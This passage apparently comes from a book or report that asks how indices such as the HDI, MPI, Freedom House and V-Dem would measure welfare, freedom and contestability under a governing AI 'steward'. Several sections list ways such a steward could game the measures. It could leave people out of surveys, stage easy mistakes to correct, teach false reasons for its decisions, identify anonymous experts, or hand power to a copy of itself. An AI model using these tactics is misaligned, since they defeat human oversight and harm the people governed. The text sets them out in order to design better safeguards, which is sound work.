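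The MPI still records mostly what people have rather than what they could have. A child kept at home by choice counts the same as one whose village has no school. The index also treats a household as a unit, so it cannot show when parents feed a son better than a daughter. Sen used death rates to detect this kind of discrimination.

### How much an average can hide

UNDP also publishes an inequality-adjusted HDI, which lowers each component according to how unequally people share it. The adjustment uses a measure that the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970:

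A = 1 − (geometric mean ÷ arithmetic mean)

If everyone has the same amount, the two means are equal and A is zero. The more unequal the shares, the further the geometric mean falls below the arithmetic mean. UNDP multiplies each component index by (1 − A) and combines the results as before. This adjustment lowers Nepal's HDI for 2023 from 0.622 to 0.437. In UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex I HDI Table* (2025), it lowers the world's HDI from 0.756 to 0.590.

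These are large penalties, but they can be very small where they seem most needed. Suppose that 90 people live to 90 and 10 people die at 30:

arithmetic mean = (90 × 90 + 10 × 30) ÷ 100 = 84 years

geometric mean = 90^0.9 × 30^0.1 ≈ 80.6 years

A = 1 − 80.6 ÷ 84 ≈ 4%

If an AI steward singled out a tenth of its people to die at 30 while everyone else lived to 90, life expectancy would be 84 and the penalty for inequality of lifespan would be 4%. UNDP's figures for the United Kingdom and Canada are 3.9% and 4.3%, which come from ordinary variation in when people die, so the steward would look about the same on this measure. Its inequality-adjusted health score would be 0.945, the same as Iceland's in 2023. In the full index, which takes the cube root of the product of its three components, the 4% penalty shrinks to about 1.4%.

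Even with the adjustment, a steward can score higher by creating inequality. Suppose 100 people would each have lived to 80. A policy that gives 90 of them ten more years and takes 50 years from each of the other 10 raises the arithmetic mean from 80 to 84 and the geometric mean from 80 to 80.6.

UNDP could penalise inequality more heavily. Atkinson's general formula has a parameter, ε, for how much extra weight the worse-off receive, and UNDP sets it at 1. For any other value, the formula replaces the geometric mean with

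[average of (lifespan)^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

The result is the lifespan which, if everyone had it, would be as good by that standard as the unequal distribution.

| ε | Equally good lifespan for everyone | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0 years | 0% |
| 1 | 80.6 years | 4% |
| 2 | 75.0 years | 11% |
| 5 | 52.0 years | 38% |
| Infinite | 30.0 years | 64% |

The policy ranks above everyone living to 80 at ε = 1 but below it at ε = 2. Statistics can't settle which value of ε is right, because the choice depends on how much more a year of life should count when it goes to someone who has had few. Any population average of people's power over their own lives requires a similar choice.

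Because the index adjusts health, education and income separately, it also does not show whether the same people do badly on all three. UNDP acknowledges this fault, which a higher ε would not correct. Deaton (2003), in *Health, Inequality, and Economic Development*, observes that people with low incomes also tend to have poor health, so the gap between rich and poor is wider than income alone suggests.

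### What serving everyone could mean

People who say that a steward should serve everyone may mean different things, and the policy that takes fifty years from ten people helps distinguish these meanings.

**Total or average benefit.** On this view a year is worth the same whoever gets it, so the policy is good because it adds 900 years and removes 500. The best argument for this view is impartiality. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in a society would choose the society with the highest average welfare. A steward that cared only about the average would still often have reason to help the poor first. Deaton shows that if extra income improves health most among people who have little, moving money from rich to poor raises average health. He cites an American calculation that people with family incomes above $50,000 in 1980 could expect to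 live about 25% longer than those with incomes below $5,000, though some of that gap must exist because illness reduces income.

That reason disappears when the worst-off are expensive to help. A steward maximising the average would then spend the money on someone else and accept the ten early deaths. Defenders can reply that the standard is average welfare, and that the years from 80 to 90 may contain less welfare than the years from 30 to 40. On that standard, the steward might save the ten people, but only if the difference is large enough.

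Totals and averages can also move in opposite directions when the steward can influence births. It could raise the total by adding a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living, or raise the average by preventing the births of people who would be less happy than most.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In the lifespan case, any finite ε above zero expresses a version of this view. The view is attractive because it favours the ten people without treating equality as good in itself. Someone who valued only equality would see something good in making the other 90 die at 30 too, but a prioritarian would not, because it would help nobody.

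Prioritarianism has difficulty with cases where many small benefits outweigh one large loss. At ε = 1, one extra year of life for about 100 people who would otherwise die at 90 outweighs one person dying at 30 rather than 90. The number is 60 under a plain average and 182 at ε = 2. For any finite ε, some number of people is enough, and a steward responsible for eight billion people could easily reach it.

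John Rawls's difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged group. Rawls meant it for a society's basic institutions, ranked it below equal basic liberties, and measured advantage by goods such as income and wealth rather than years lived. Under a stricter rule, leximin, the best policy is the one whose worst-off people fare best, with ties decided by comparing the next worst-off, and so on. Either approach would rule out the policy that takes fifty years from ten people.

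Like Harsanyi, Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would be. But he argued that they should not treat the choice as a gamble with known odds, because they would have to live with the result and could not bargain again. This argument is stronger for people choosing a steward, whose authority lasts, than for voters choosing a government for four years.

Leximin might require everyone else to give up too much. If the worst-off person has an incurable illness, it would let the steward take ten years of life from each of a million healthier people to give her one more day, provided they remained better off than she was. Leximin also works badly with individual lifespans. In any large population some babies die within hours of birth, so the shortest lifespan is close to zero under every steward and cannot be used to compare them, though leximin can still compare the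 number of such deaths.

**A floor for each person.** Sufficientarians, such as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, think what matters is that everyone has enough. This seems to explain what is wrong with the lives of the ten people who died at 30. Their early deaths would have been just as bad for them if everyone else had lived to 70 instead of 90. Requiring that each person have enough also prevents the steward from making up for a ruined life with small gains to other people.

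But someone has to decide where the floor is, and a steward that counts only the people below it will concentrate on those who are easiest to lift above it. The MPI has this problem in a mild form. If a steward connects a family with a score of 6/18 to the electricity grid, the family's score drops below the cut-off and its entire 6/18 disappears from the index, including the deprivations it still has. Connecting a family of the same size with a score of 15/18 removes only 1/18. The steward gets six times as much credit for helping the family that needs it less. A steward judged by a floor also has no reason to improve life for anyone above it.

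None of these standards is adequate alone. A reasonable way to judge a steward would be to set a floor, refuse to let gains elsewhere offset shortfalls below it, give priority to the people furthest below it, and give some weight to benefits above it. The floor would have to be a limit on risk, such as a maximum chance of dying before 40, rather than a guaranteed lifespan, because even an excellent steward cannot prevent every early death. People could not tell from one death whether a steward broke that limit, so they would need to know the death rates of the groups the dead belonged to.

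### People whom surveys miss

Small groups barely affect national figures. Suppose that one person in 1,000 belongs to a minority whose members are all poor, and that researchers interview 10,000 people chosen at random. The sample will include about ten members of the minority. If 20% of the country is poor, the margin of error on the national poverty rate is about 0.8 percentage points, while the whole minority contributes only 0.1 points to that rate. The steward could lift the whole minority out of poverty, or push a group of the same size into it, without detectably changing the survey result.

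Household surveys usually begin with a list of dwellings, so they also miss people who sleep on the street or live in prisons, barracks and hospitals. People without papers may avoid anyone who looks official. The definitions exclude some people too. The MPI's nutrition test covers adults only up to the age of 70, so a hungry widow of 75 who lives alone does not count as undernourished.

Leaving people out of the data can make a steward look better. If the ten people who died at 30 were missing from every register, the recorded mean lifespan would be 90 and the penalty for inequality would be zero. UNDP's table also has no inequality-adjusted HDI for some entire countries, including Cuba, Saudi Arabia and North Korea, because UNDP lacks the data.

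Surveys also go out of date. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that 95 of the 108 countries in the MPI had no new survey data that year. Updated population estimates alone raised the number of poor people in those countries by 15.8 million. If a steward impoverished a group the month after a survey, the index would not show it until the next survey.

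Reporting results separately for each group solves part of the problem. In the lifespan example, one group would average 90 years and the other 30, making the gap obvious. The 2026 MPI gives figures for 1,360 regions in 100 countries. But regional figures reveal a neglected minority only if its members live close together. If the ten people were spread evenly between two regions of 50, each region would report an average of 84.

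Researchers therefore need to be able to divide the data by sex, ethnicity, disability, legal status and any other characteristic that might matter, and the steward should not control the categories. They should also report the full distribution of results, including how many people die before 40, which can reveal early deaths even if nobody has thought of the right category. For small groups, they would have to deliberately interview extra members. If a random sample includes only ten members of a group and half the group is poor, the estimate of the group's poverty rate has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

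Dividing the data more finely also produces false alarms. If researchers interview 100 people in each of 100 groups, and exactly 20% of every group is poor, chance alone will probably make the worst group look about 30% poor. They should interview a new sample from that group before concluding that the steward has neglected it.

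## Political freedom indices applied to rule by an AI

Two projects try to measure whether people have any say over who governs them, which the Human Development Index and the Multidimensional Poverty Index do not measure. Freedom House, an American non-profit organisation, publishes *Freedom in the World*. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, publishes indices of several kinds of democracy. Both ask experts detailed questions about each country. The questions were written with human rulers in mind, so some are hard to answer for an AI steward.

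### How Freedom House scores a country

Freedom House (2026) used 134 analysts and 28 advisers to assess 195 countries and 13 territories. The analysts score each place from 0 to 4 on 25 questions. Ten questions concern political rights, such as fair elections and freedom to form parties, and fifteen concern civil liberties, such as free speech, independent courts and freedom to travel. A country can therefore score up to 40 for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, though it can lose up to four points if its government is deliberately changing the ethnic make-up of the population.

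Freedom House converts each total to a rating from 1 (best) to 7 and averages the two ratings to decide whether a country is Free, Partly Free or Not Free. An average of 2.5 or lower makes a country Free, and 5.5 or higher makes it Not Free.

Analysts start from the previous year's score and usually change it only in response to an event, such as a crackdown on the media or a country's first free election. This keeps scores consistent from year to year, but it makes gradual change easier to miss than a coup. If ministers followed an AI's advice on a few more subjects every year, there might never be an event that prompted analysts to lower the score.

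### How V-Dem scores a country

V-Dem's electoral democracy index has five components, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials (E), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), the share of people who can vote (S), and freedom of expression and information (X). Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, give the formula:

electoral democracy = ½ × (E × C × A × S × X) + ½ × (E/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4)

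Every component is essential in the first half, since a zero on any of them makes the product zero. In the second half, strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. A country with perfect scores on every other component that let only half its adults vote would score 0.72 overall.

The liberal democracy index also measures limits on government. It combines the electoral score (P) with a liberal score (L), which averages three components: equality before the law and individual liberty, how far courts constrain the executive, and how far the legislature does.

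liberal democracy = ¼ × P^1.585 + ¼ × L + ½ × P^1.585 × L

V-Dem's researchers chose the exponent so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect liberal score would get 0.5 overall.

V-Dem tries to find at least five experts for each question that calls for judgement, including at least three nationals or permanent residents of the country being rated. The experts work separately. Because they may interpret the same rating scale differently, a statistical model estimates how strict and reliable each expert is and adjusts for both. To help the model compare standards between countries, V-Dem asks some experts to rate a second country and invites all of them to rate short descriptions of imaginary countries.

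The results come with a margin of uncertainty. In its statement on the 2026 data, V-Dem puts the United States at 0.57 on the liberal index for 2025, with a range of 0.51 to 0.62. The score was 0.75 the year before.

### Scoring one imagined case

Suppose an AI sets a country's policies. Voters still elect a parliament and a prime minister, who always follow the AI's advice, though no law says they must. People can speak freely and join any group they like. Judges decide ordinary cases independently but defer to the AI whenever someone challenges one of its decisions. The AI otherwise treats people well. The table applies Freedom House's 25 questions to this country.

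| What the question concerns | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Elected legislature; fair electoral laws | Pass (both) | Elections are free and fair |
| Elected head of government "or other chief national authority" | Unclear | Voters chose the prime minister but not the AI |
| Freedom to form parties; political rights for all groups | Pass (both) | Nobody restricts either |
| Opposition's chance of gaining power | Unclear | It can win every office, but the offices do not set policy |
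| Political choices free from outside domination | Unclear | The AI has the last word but does not threaten or bribe anyone |
| Elected representatives determine policy | Fail | The AI does |
| Safeguards against corruption | Unclear | The AI has no bank account, but its developers might have shaped its decisions for their own benefit |
| Open government | Unclear | Every document may be public without anyone understanding the AI's reasons |
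| Free media; religious freedom; academic freedom | Pass (all three) | Speech is unrestricted |
| Private speech without fear of surveillance | Unclear | The AI punishes nobody but may overhear everything |
| Assembly; campaign groups and charities; trade unions | Pass (all three) | Association is unrestricted |
| Independent courts | Fail | Judges defer to the AI |
| Due process | Unclear | Hearings are fair unless they concern the AI's decisions |
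| Physical safety; equal treatment; movement; property; family life; economic opportunity | Pass (all six) | The AI treats people well |

If a pass earns 4 points and a failure 0, the sixteen passes give the country 64 points out of 100, which would make it Partly Free. If analysts resolved all seven unclear questions in the AI's favour, the country would score 92 and be rated Free.

Freedom House also calls a country an electoral democracy if it scores at least 7 out of 12 for its elections, 20 for political rights and 30 for civil liberties. If every unclear question were decided against the AI, this country would score 16 for political rights and miss the standard. A favourable answer to any one of the five unclear political questions would be enough to meet it.

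The most relevant question is whether elected representatives determine policy, but it is worth only 4 points. A country that let an AI make every decision would lose no more on that question than it would for banning trade unions.

The AI's defenders might dispute even that failure. Under Freedom House's guidance, a treaty ratified by a freely elected government does not usually count as improper foreign influence, even if it limits what the government can do. An elected parliament might have accepted the AI's authority in the same way. The comparison is fair if parliament can withdraw from the arrangement, as countries usually can from treaties, but it is much weaker if the power grid, the tax office and other essential services would stop working without the AI.

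Some of the unclear answers depend on wording meant for human rulers. To judge surveillance, analysts consider whether the government employs "people or groups" to report antigovernment conversations, but an AI that listened through everyone's phone would not need informers. Until its 2018 edition, Freedom House gave extra points to traditional monarchies that had no parties or serious elections but consulted the public. An AI that abolished parliament and asked everyone's opinion before each decision might have earned some of those points.

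V-Dem's electoral index is even easier for the AI to satisfy. None of the indicators V-Dem (2026) lists under it measures whether elected officials make the decisions. The indicators for the elected officials component mostly concern how people come to hold office, such as whether voters directly elect the head of government. In its codebook, V-Dem labels one version of this component "de jure", meaning according to law. The imagined country would score 1 on all five components, and so 1 overall, unless experts decided that the AI was the real head of government.

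The liberal index depends on the courts and parliament. Experts consider, among other things, whether the government obeys court rulings and whether judges are independent. A government that never loses in court can easily obey the rulings. On one common definition, a judge is independent if her rulings reflect her own sincere view of the law. A judge who defers to the AI because she sincerely believes it understands the law better than she does would meet this definition, although she provides no check on the AI.

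| How experts read the case | Electoral index | Liberal index |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is an adviser, and the courts and parliament are independent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The AI is an adviser, but the courts and parliament do not constrain it | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The AI is an unelected ruler whom neither constrains | 0.44 | 0.20 |

The last row gives elected officials the lowest possible score, 0. V-Dem's researchers say a country tends to count as a minimal democracy if it scores above about 0.5 on the electoral index, so they might or might not count this case as one. Coppedge and colleagues also remark that people can feel they live in a fairly democratic country without an elected executive, as long as they can organise and speak freely, and give Liechtenstein before 2003 as their example.

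### The kind master

Several of the unclear answers depend on whether unused power makes people less free. On one view, associated with Thomas Hobbes and Isaiah Berlin, you are free to the extent that other people do not interfere with what you could do. By that standard, an enslaved person whose master never gives orders, punishes or gets in the way is free while this lasts. Slavery is still wrong, but for some reason other than a present loss of freedom.

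The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks this misses what is wrong with having a master. The master could change his mind tomorrow and the enslaved person could not stop him, so she has reason to watch his moods, flatter him and keep quiet. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it.

Berlin accepted that a prisoner does not become free by ceasing to want to leave, because freedom depends on which doors are open, whether or not the prisoner wants to go through them. Pettit starts from this point and imagines a prisoner who charms the guard into leaving the door unlocked. He argues that if people cannot free themselves by changing their own wishes, they cannot do it by changing the guard's wishes either, so freedom requires the door to be open whatever the guard wants.

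One reply is that a prisoner who stops wanting to leave is still locked in, while one who charms the guard into letting her out has gained something real, even if she owes it to him.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as non-interference, also argue that their view already explains most of what troubles Pettit. If the enslaved person must flatter her master to be left alone, she cannot speak her mind and then go about her business. The master's power has removed that combination of actions, even if he never punishes her. Carter and Kramer would still disagree with Pettit about a master who almost certainly would not interfere whatever she did. They would say she is almost completely free, while Pettit would say she is still unfree.

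Critics also object that non-domination is impossible, because your neighbours could always unite against you and a state strong enough to stop them could oppress you itself. Pettit answers that an unorganised crowd is not yet an agent with power over you, and that a state does not dominate people who share equal control over it. Neither answer would help the imagined AI much, because it can act as a single agent and people's control over it is in doubt. Some people might deny that an AI is an agent, but Pettit's complaint would then apply to whoever could redirect it.

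Pettit allows that interference you control need not dominate you. If you ask a friend to hide the key to your drinks cabinet and return it only with a day's notice, he interferes with you on your own terms. The officials who follow the AI could be in the same position, but only if they really could reject its advice. If they could but never do, the AI does not dominate them. They might still be in what Immanuel Kant called self-imposed immaturity, which Fourie explains as failing to use your own reason without guidance when you are able to.

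The two accounts also differ on how much a steward's benevolence matters. If freedom is non-interference, evidence of benevolence is also evidence that people will stay free, because a benevolent steward is less likely to interfere without good reason. But if freedom is non-domination, people who cannot check a steward's power are unfree even if the steward is perfectly benevolent.

### What an index would have to record

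An index of non-interference would record arrests, bans, censored articles and jobs lost for speaking out. Much of what Freedom House asks about civil liberties concerns such interference. To cover future interference, the index would also need estimates of how likely the steward would be to interfere if people did things they have not yet tried.

In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Carter argued that a person's overall freedom could in principle be measured by counting the combinations of actions open to her, weighting each by the probability that nobody will prevent it, and comparing the total with what she could have done without interference. Suppose someone can criticise the steward or stay silent, and can keep her job or leave it, which makes four combinations. If critics always lose their jobs, she cannot criticise the steward and stay employed, so her freedom is 75%. If critics have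 a 10% chance of losing their jobs, her freedom is (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 97.5%. If the chance is 0.1%, her freedom is 99.975%. Pettit would say that the problem remains even at 99.975% if the steward could raise the chance of dismissal to 100% whenever it liked.

Carter also has to explain why some freedoms seem more important than others. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which banned religion but had very few traffic lights. London drivers must have stopped at red lights far more often than officials stopped Albanians from worshipping, so a count of restrictions might make Albania the freer country. Carter replied that a red light only delays a driver, while a ban on religion rules out a vast number of combinations of actions over a lifetime. This is a good reply, but nobody has a practical way to count the combinations, and the count depends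 on how finely one divides actions. Researchers have proposed simpler measures of how many different futures a person could still reach.

An index of non-domination would have to record powers as well as events. Its items would include whether the steward could cut off a city's electricity without anyone else's agreement, whether parliament could refuse the steward's advice and still run the hospitals, and whether people have ever reversed one of the steward's decisions.

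Freedom House and V-Dem both give more weight to what happens in practice than to what the law says, which is sensible for human governments because many dictatorships have good constitutions. But unused power has little visible effect in practice, so the indices can miss it. One Freedom House question partly addresses this by having analysts consider whether the formal political system gives overriding authority to bodies that voters cannot hold to account. That question might still miss an AI whose authority rested on habit, because the AI would have no such formal authority.

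### Whether expert judgement can be trusted

Better questions would still need people to answer them, and political scientists disagree about how far to trust experts' answers. According to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Freedom House report* (2026), Freedom House found that freedom declined in 54 countries in 2025 and improved in 35, the twentieth consecutive year of global decline. The share of the world's people living in Free countries fell from 46% to 21% over two decades. Most of that fall comes from a single decision in 2021, when Freedom House reclassified India, which has about 18% of the world's people, as Partly Free.

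In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng asked whether such a decline also appears in facts that require little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections and whether leaders respect term limits. They found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. Experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of alarming news coverage, or leaders may have turned to subtler methods that only experts notice. Little and Meng could not rule out the second explanation, but thought the existing evidence did not justify it.

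Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, replied that the objective indicators cover only part of democracy, and that choosing and defining them also takes judgement. They also checked whether V-Dem's experts had become harsher over time and found little evidence that this explained the decline.

The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, because a serious decline in a minority of countries could fit both the expert ratings and fairly flat global averages. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline “unprecedented”* reports that nearly a quarter of countries were becoming less democratic in 2025. But according to V-Dem's statement on the data, most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015.

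The imagined AI would do well on every objective indicator. Incumbents would lose elections, leaders would leave office on time and no journalist would be in prison. If Little and Meng are right that experts can drift towards pessimism, low ratings for this country might reflect fear of AI rather than anything the AI had done. But only experts could notice that the elected government no longer governed. They might also notice late, because V-Dem's experts rate the conduct of elections only in election years.

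### Experts who live under the system they rate

V-Dem's methods deal well with experts who make different mistakes. Suppose five experts rate a country and each is typically wrong by half a point, in a random direction. The average will typically be wrong by only about 0.22 points. But if all five read the same misleading reports and rate the country half a point too high, the average will also be half a point too high.

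V-Dem's model would make this worse because its margin of uncertainty narrows when experts agree. Five experts who had relied on the same AI for their information would produce a narrow margin around a wrong answer. The model also gives less weight to experts who consistently differ from the rest, so it might discount one who had found out independently how the AI made its decisions.

The imaginary countries would help with only part of the problem. All the experts rating an imaginary country read the same description, so differences between their ratings show whether they apply different standards. If experts living under an AI came to regard obedient courts as normal, their ratings of these countries might reveal it, provided that V-Dem could compare them with ratings by experts living elsewhere. But the descriptions cannot reveal that experts have false information about a real country.

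People do not necessarily go easy on their own governments. Coppedge and colleagues tested whether experts' personal characteristics predicted their ratings and found that only country of origin consistently did, with experts rating their own countries more harshly than outsiders did. But those experts could usually check official claims against foreign news, colleagues abroad and their own experience. Someone who relied on the steward to search the archives, translate foreign newspapers and summarise court rulings would have fewer ways to find out that it was wrong.

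Finding independent experts would also be hard. V-Dem avoids people who depend on powerful actors or might be afraid of them. If an AI ran the universities, banks and hospitals, this criterion would exclude almost everyone in the country. V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret, partly to protect them from repressive governments. But they submit their ratings online, so an AI that ran the network might be able to identify them.

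V-Dem could ask experts for their sources. The model could then count five experts who relied on the same source as closer to one expert than to five. It could also give more weight to people with first-hand knowledge, such as a former minister who had tried to reject the AI's advice and could describe what happened.

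## Measuring dissent and the ability to contest the steward

A low count of protests, lawsuits and complaints against an AI steward could have several explanations. People may be content, or they may be afraid or think that objecting would change nothing. They may also never have formed an objection, because they do not know what the steward has decided or because it has shaped how they see the decision.

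A rise in complaints is no easier to interpret. People complain more when complaining works, so a steward that began correcting its mistakes might receive more complaints than one that ignored them.

The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what you want because honesty would harm you. It hides discontent from rulers and from other discontented people, who may be waiting for others to act. Suppose ten people want to protest against the steward. The first will protest alone, the second will join if one other person is protesting, the third if two others are, and so on, so all ten protest. If the second person becomes slightly more cautious and waits for two others, only the first protests, although everyone dislikes the steward as much as before.

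### Estimating hidden opinion

A list experiment lets people reveal an opinion without admitting to it. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, describe how they used one in Russia. In January 2015 interviewers from the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, showed one randomly chosen group a list of three politicians and asked how many they supported, but not which ones. A second group saw the same list with Vladimir Putin added. The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92. Since chance alone decided who saw which list, the difference estimates support for Putin:

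1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81, or 81%

When interviewers asked directly, 86% said they supported him. The gap was small enough to be due to chance, so there was little sign that people were lying.

Later surveys produced much larger gaps, which on their own would suggest that many Russians had begun to hide their opposition. But the researchers also ran placebo experiments with figures such as Fidel Castro and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, about whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie.

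| Person and date | Support when asked directly | Support in list experiments | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, March 2015 | 88% | 79–80% | 8–9 |
| Castro, March 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 55–63% | 21–29 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 23–40% | 14–31 |

The gaps for the placebo figures were about as large as the gaps for Putin. The likely cause is artificial deflation, respondents' tendency to undercount more as a list gets longer. If it lowered the estimates for Putin and Brezhnev equally in June 2021, it explains all of Putin's gap.

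Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot rule out some falsification. Taking the gaps at face value would mean that Russians lied about Castro and Brezhnev roughly as much as about Putin, but were honest about Alexei Navalny, an opposition leader whom the government had just arrested. Navalny's support in March 2021 was 22% when interviewers asked directly and 23% in the list experiment.

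List experiments have other weaknesses. Someone who supports nobody on the list has to answer "none", which reveals that he does not support Putin, so he may claim to support one politician instead. PONARS Eurasia's *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, a memo by the same researchers, calculates that if everyone who claimed in January 2015 to support exactly one politician really supported none, Putin's support would have been 44–47%. The researchers find that implausible. List experiments are also imprecise. With about 1,600 people, the margin of error was around 2 percentage points for the direct question and 10 for the list, so matching the direct question's precision would take about 25 times as many people.

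The method protects people only if nobody can work out their opinion from the number they give, but an AI steward that had read their messages for years might already have identified it. People who suspected this would have no more reason to be honest about the list than about the direct question. Interviewers who used paper and were outside the steward's control might reassure some of them.

No list experiment can detect an objection that someone never formed. The memo makes a similar point about Russia, where sincere support for Putin may result partly from favourable media coverage. To look for such unformed objections, researchers could give a random half of their sample an accurate account of a decision and its likely effects, then ask everyone for their opinion. If 10% of people object without the account and 35% object with it, ignorance was reducing dissent by about 25 percentage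 points. The method's main weakness is that whoever writes the account could slant it.

### Criticism without organisation

Some governments let people criticise them openly but stop them from acting on that criticism. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected posts on 85 topics from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011. Their software saved the posts before censors could read them, then checked which were still online. Censors had removed about 13%, usually within a day.

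The researchers identified 87 sudden bursts of discussion and traced each to an event. They then compared the share of posts that censors removed during each burst with the share removed on the same topic at other times. On average, the removal rate during a burst was 27 percentage points higher for protests and other events that might bring people together, 1 point lower for government policies, and 4 points lower for other news. Censors were no more likely to remove a post that harshly criticised the state, unless it criticised the censors themselves.

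Censors also removed posts that supported the government if they concerned collective action. On one local site they deleted every post backing an environmental campaigner whom the central government supported, probably because he had a record of organising people. They also heavily censored a false rumour that salt protects against radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with politics, but it had sent crowds out to buy salt.

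King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, tested the finding with an experiment. They opened accounts on 100 sites, wrote their own posts and randomly assigned which kind each account would submit. This let them observe posts that sites held back before publication, which the first study had missed. They found the same pattern. They also set up a social media site in China and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it.

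Neither study could count what people were too frightened to write, and both describe China in the early 2010s. *Dilemma of Criticism* accepts that the evidence for the collective-action explanation is strong but argues that the explanation cannot account for every decision to censor.

A ruler has good reason to allow criticism. King and colleagues point out that the leadership can learn from it which local officials are corrupt or incompetent, and replace them before anger spreads. An AI steward could go further by reading every complaint and acting on most of them. People would be better off, and an index of free expression would show that they could say what they liked, but they might still be unable to meet, organise and remove the steward.

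A count of published criticism does not show whether the steward suppresses attempts to organise. To test this, researchers could submit pairs of equally harsh posts, one of which also gives a time and place to meet, and compare how often each kind stays up. They would have to keep the steward from recognising the test, which would be harder than hiding it from human censors.

### From learning of a decision to replacing the decider

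Contestability is people's practical ability to challenge, reverse or replace the steward's decisions, and to challenge or replace the steward itself. People must complete five steps to do this. The table lists a proposed measure for each step and one way a steward could make the result look better than it is.

| Step | Possible measure | How a steward could stage it |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the decision | Share of affected people who can tell an interviewer what the steward decided and why | Teach everyone a simple reason that is not the real one |
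| Object | Share of people who think a decision wrong and lodge a challenge | Invite challenges to trivial decisions |
| Be heard by someone independent | Share of challenges that go to people whom the steward does not appoint, pay or advise | Leave the judges alone but select the evidence they see |
| Get it reversed | Share of challenges upheld when losing costs the steward something, and time to reversal | Make mistakes on purpose and correct them quickly |
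| Replace the decider | Whether any town or service has switched to another decider, and how long it took | Hand over to a copy of itself under another name |

The steps multiply. Suppose that 80% of people wronged by a decision learn of it, half of those object, an independent body hears 90% of the objections, and 40% of those succeed. The share of wrongs that anyone puts right is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.144, or about 14%

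A steward could truthfully advertise the 90% while doing nothing about the half who never object. Publishing the product would make that harder.

The share of challenges upheld means little unless researchers count the cases that matter to the steward separately. Suppose people win 300 of 1,000 challenges, a success rate of 30%. If they won 299 of 950 cases about parking fines but only one of 50 about the steward's own powers, their success rate in the cases that matter to the steward is 2%. An independent body would have to decide which cases belong in that group before anyone knows the results.

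If only 2% of challenges to decisions about the steward's powers succeed, the decisions may be good or the judges may be obedient, just as people who don't complain may be content or afraid. Reviewers could help to distinguish good decisions from obedient judges by examining a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody had challenged. If they found serious faults in a fifth of the decisions about the steward's powers, the 2% success rate would be strong evidence that challenges weren't being judged fairly. People will disagree about what counts as a fault, so the reviewers should publish their reasons. Random sampling would also expose a steward that deliberately made easy mistakes so that it could correct them, because those mistakes would raise its overall error rate.

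Average time to reversal can also be misleading, because it leaves out cases that are still undecided. If a steward reverses 60 of 100 bad decisions within a month and leaves the other 40 undecided for years, the average for completed cases is under a month. A better measure is the share of all challenges that end in reversal within, say, 90 days of being lodged. The limit should be shorter for decisions that soon become impossible to undo, such as an order to demolish a house.

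Letting people contest the steward's decisions can also do harm. They may overturn decisions that protect an unpopular minority, and those with money and free time will bring more challenges than those without. A steward that was usually right would lose some cases it should have won. These are reasons to design the procedures carefully and to let courts protect some rights against majorities, but people still need a way to correct a steward that is wrong.

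### Doing without the steward

The last step, replacing the steward, is the hardest to measure because it would rarely happen. A legal right to dismiss the steward is also of little use if nobody else can run the hospitals. An index of non-domination would therefore have to cover whether people still have the skills, records and equipment to manage without the steward.

Skills can fade while results stay good. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. After their clinics began using AI routinely, the doctors found growths less often when working without it than they had before. Loss of skill would explain the drop, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. It also doesn't show how quickly doctors would regain any lost skill with practice. A steward's health figures would not reveal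 such a decline in unaided performance as long as the AI kept working.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of losing a skill without being disempowered: people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. That is reasonable when people can choose among suppliers or relearn the old skill in time. It would be less reassuring if the steward ran the satellites and people needed to navigate to overrule it. The first skills to protect are the ones people need to check the steward's work and to keep essential services going while they replace it.

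Periodic exercises would test this directly. A city could run its water supply, courts or emergency wards without AI for a day and record how many tasks staff completed, how many errors they made and how long they took to restore normal service. A steward could inflate the results by choosing a quiet day, warning staff or preparing the work beforehand. An outside body should therefore pick the dates at random and check that the AI is off. Some exercises should outlast any stocks and schedules the AI left behind.

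The exercises would do some harm. If AI assistance lowers a hospital's death rate from 3% to 2%, working without it on one day in 100 would cause about one extra death per 10,000 patients. Where that risk seems too high, doctors could record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This measures their unaided judgement while still giving patients the benefit of the AI, but it doesn't test whether the hospital could function if the whole system stopped.

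### Indicators of human influence

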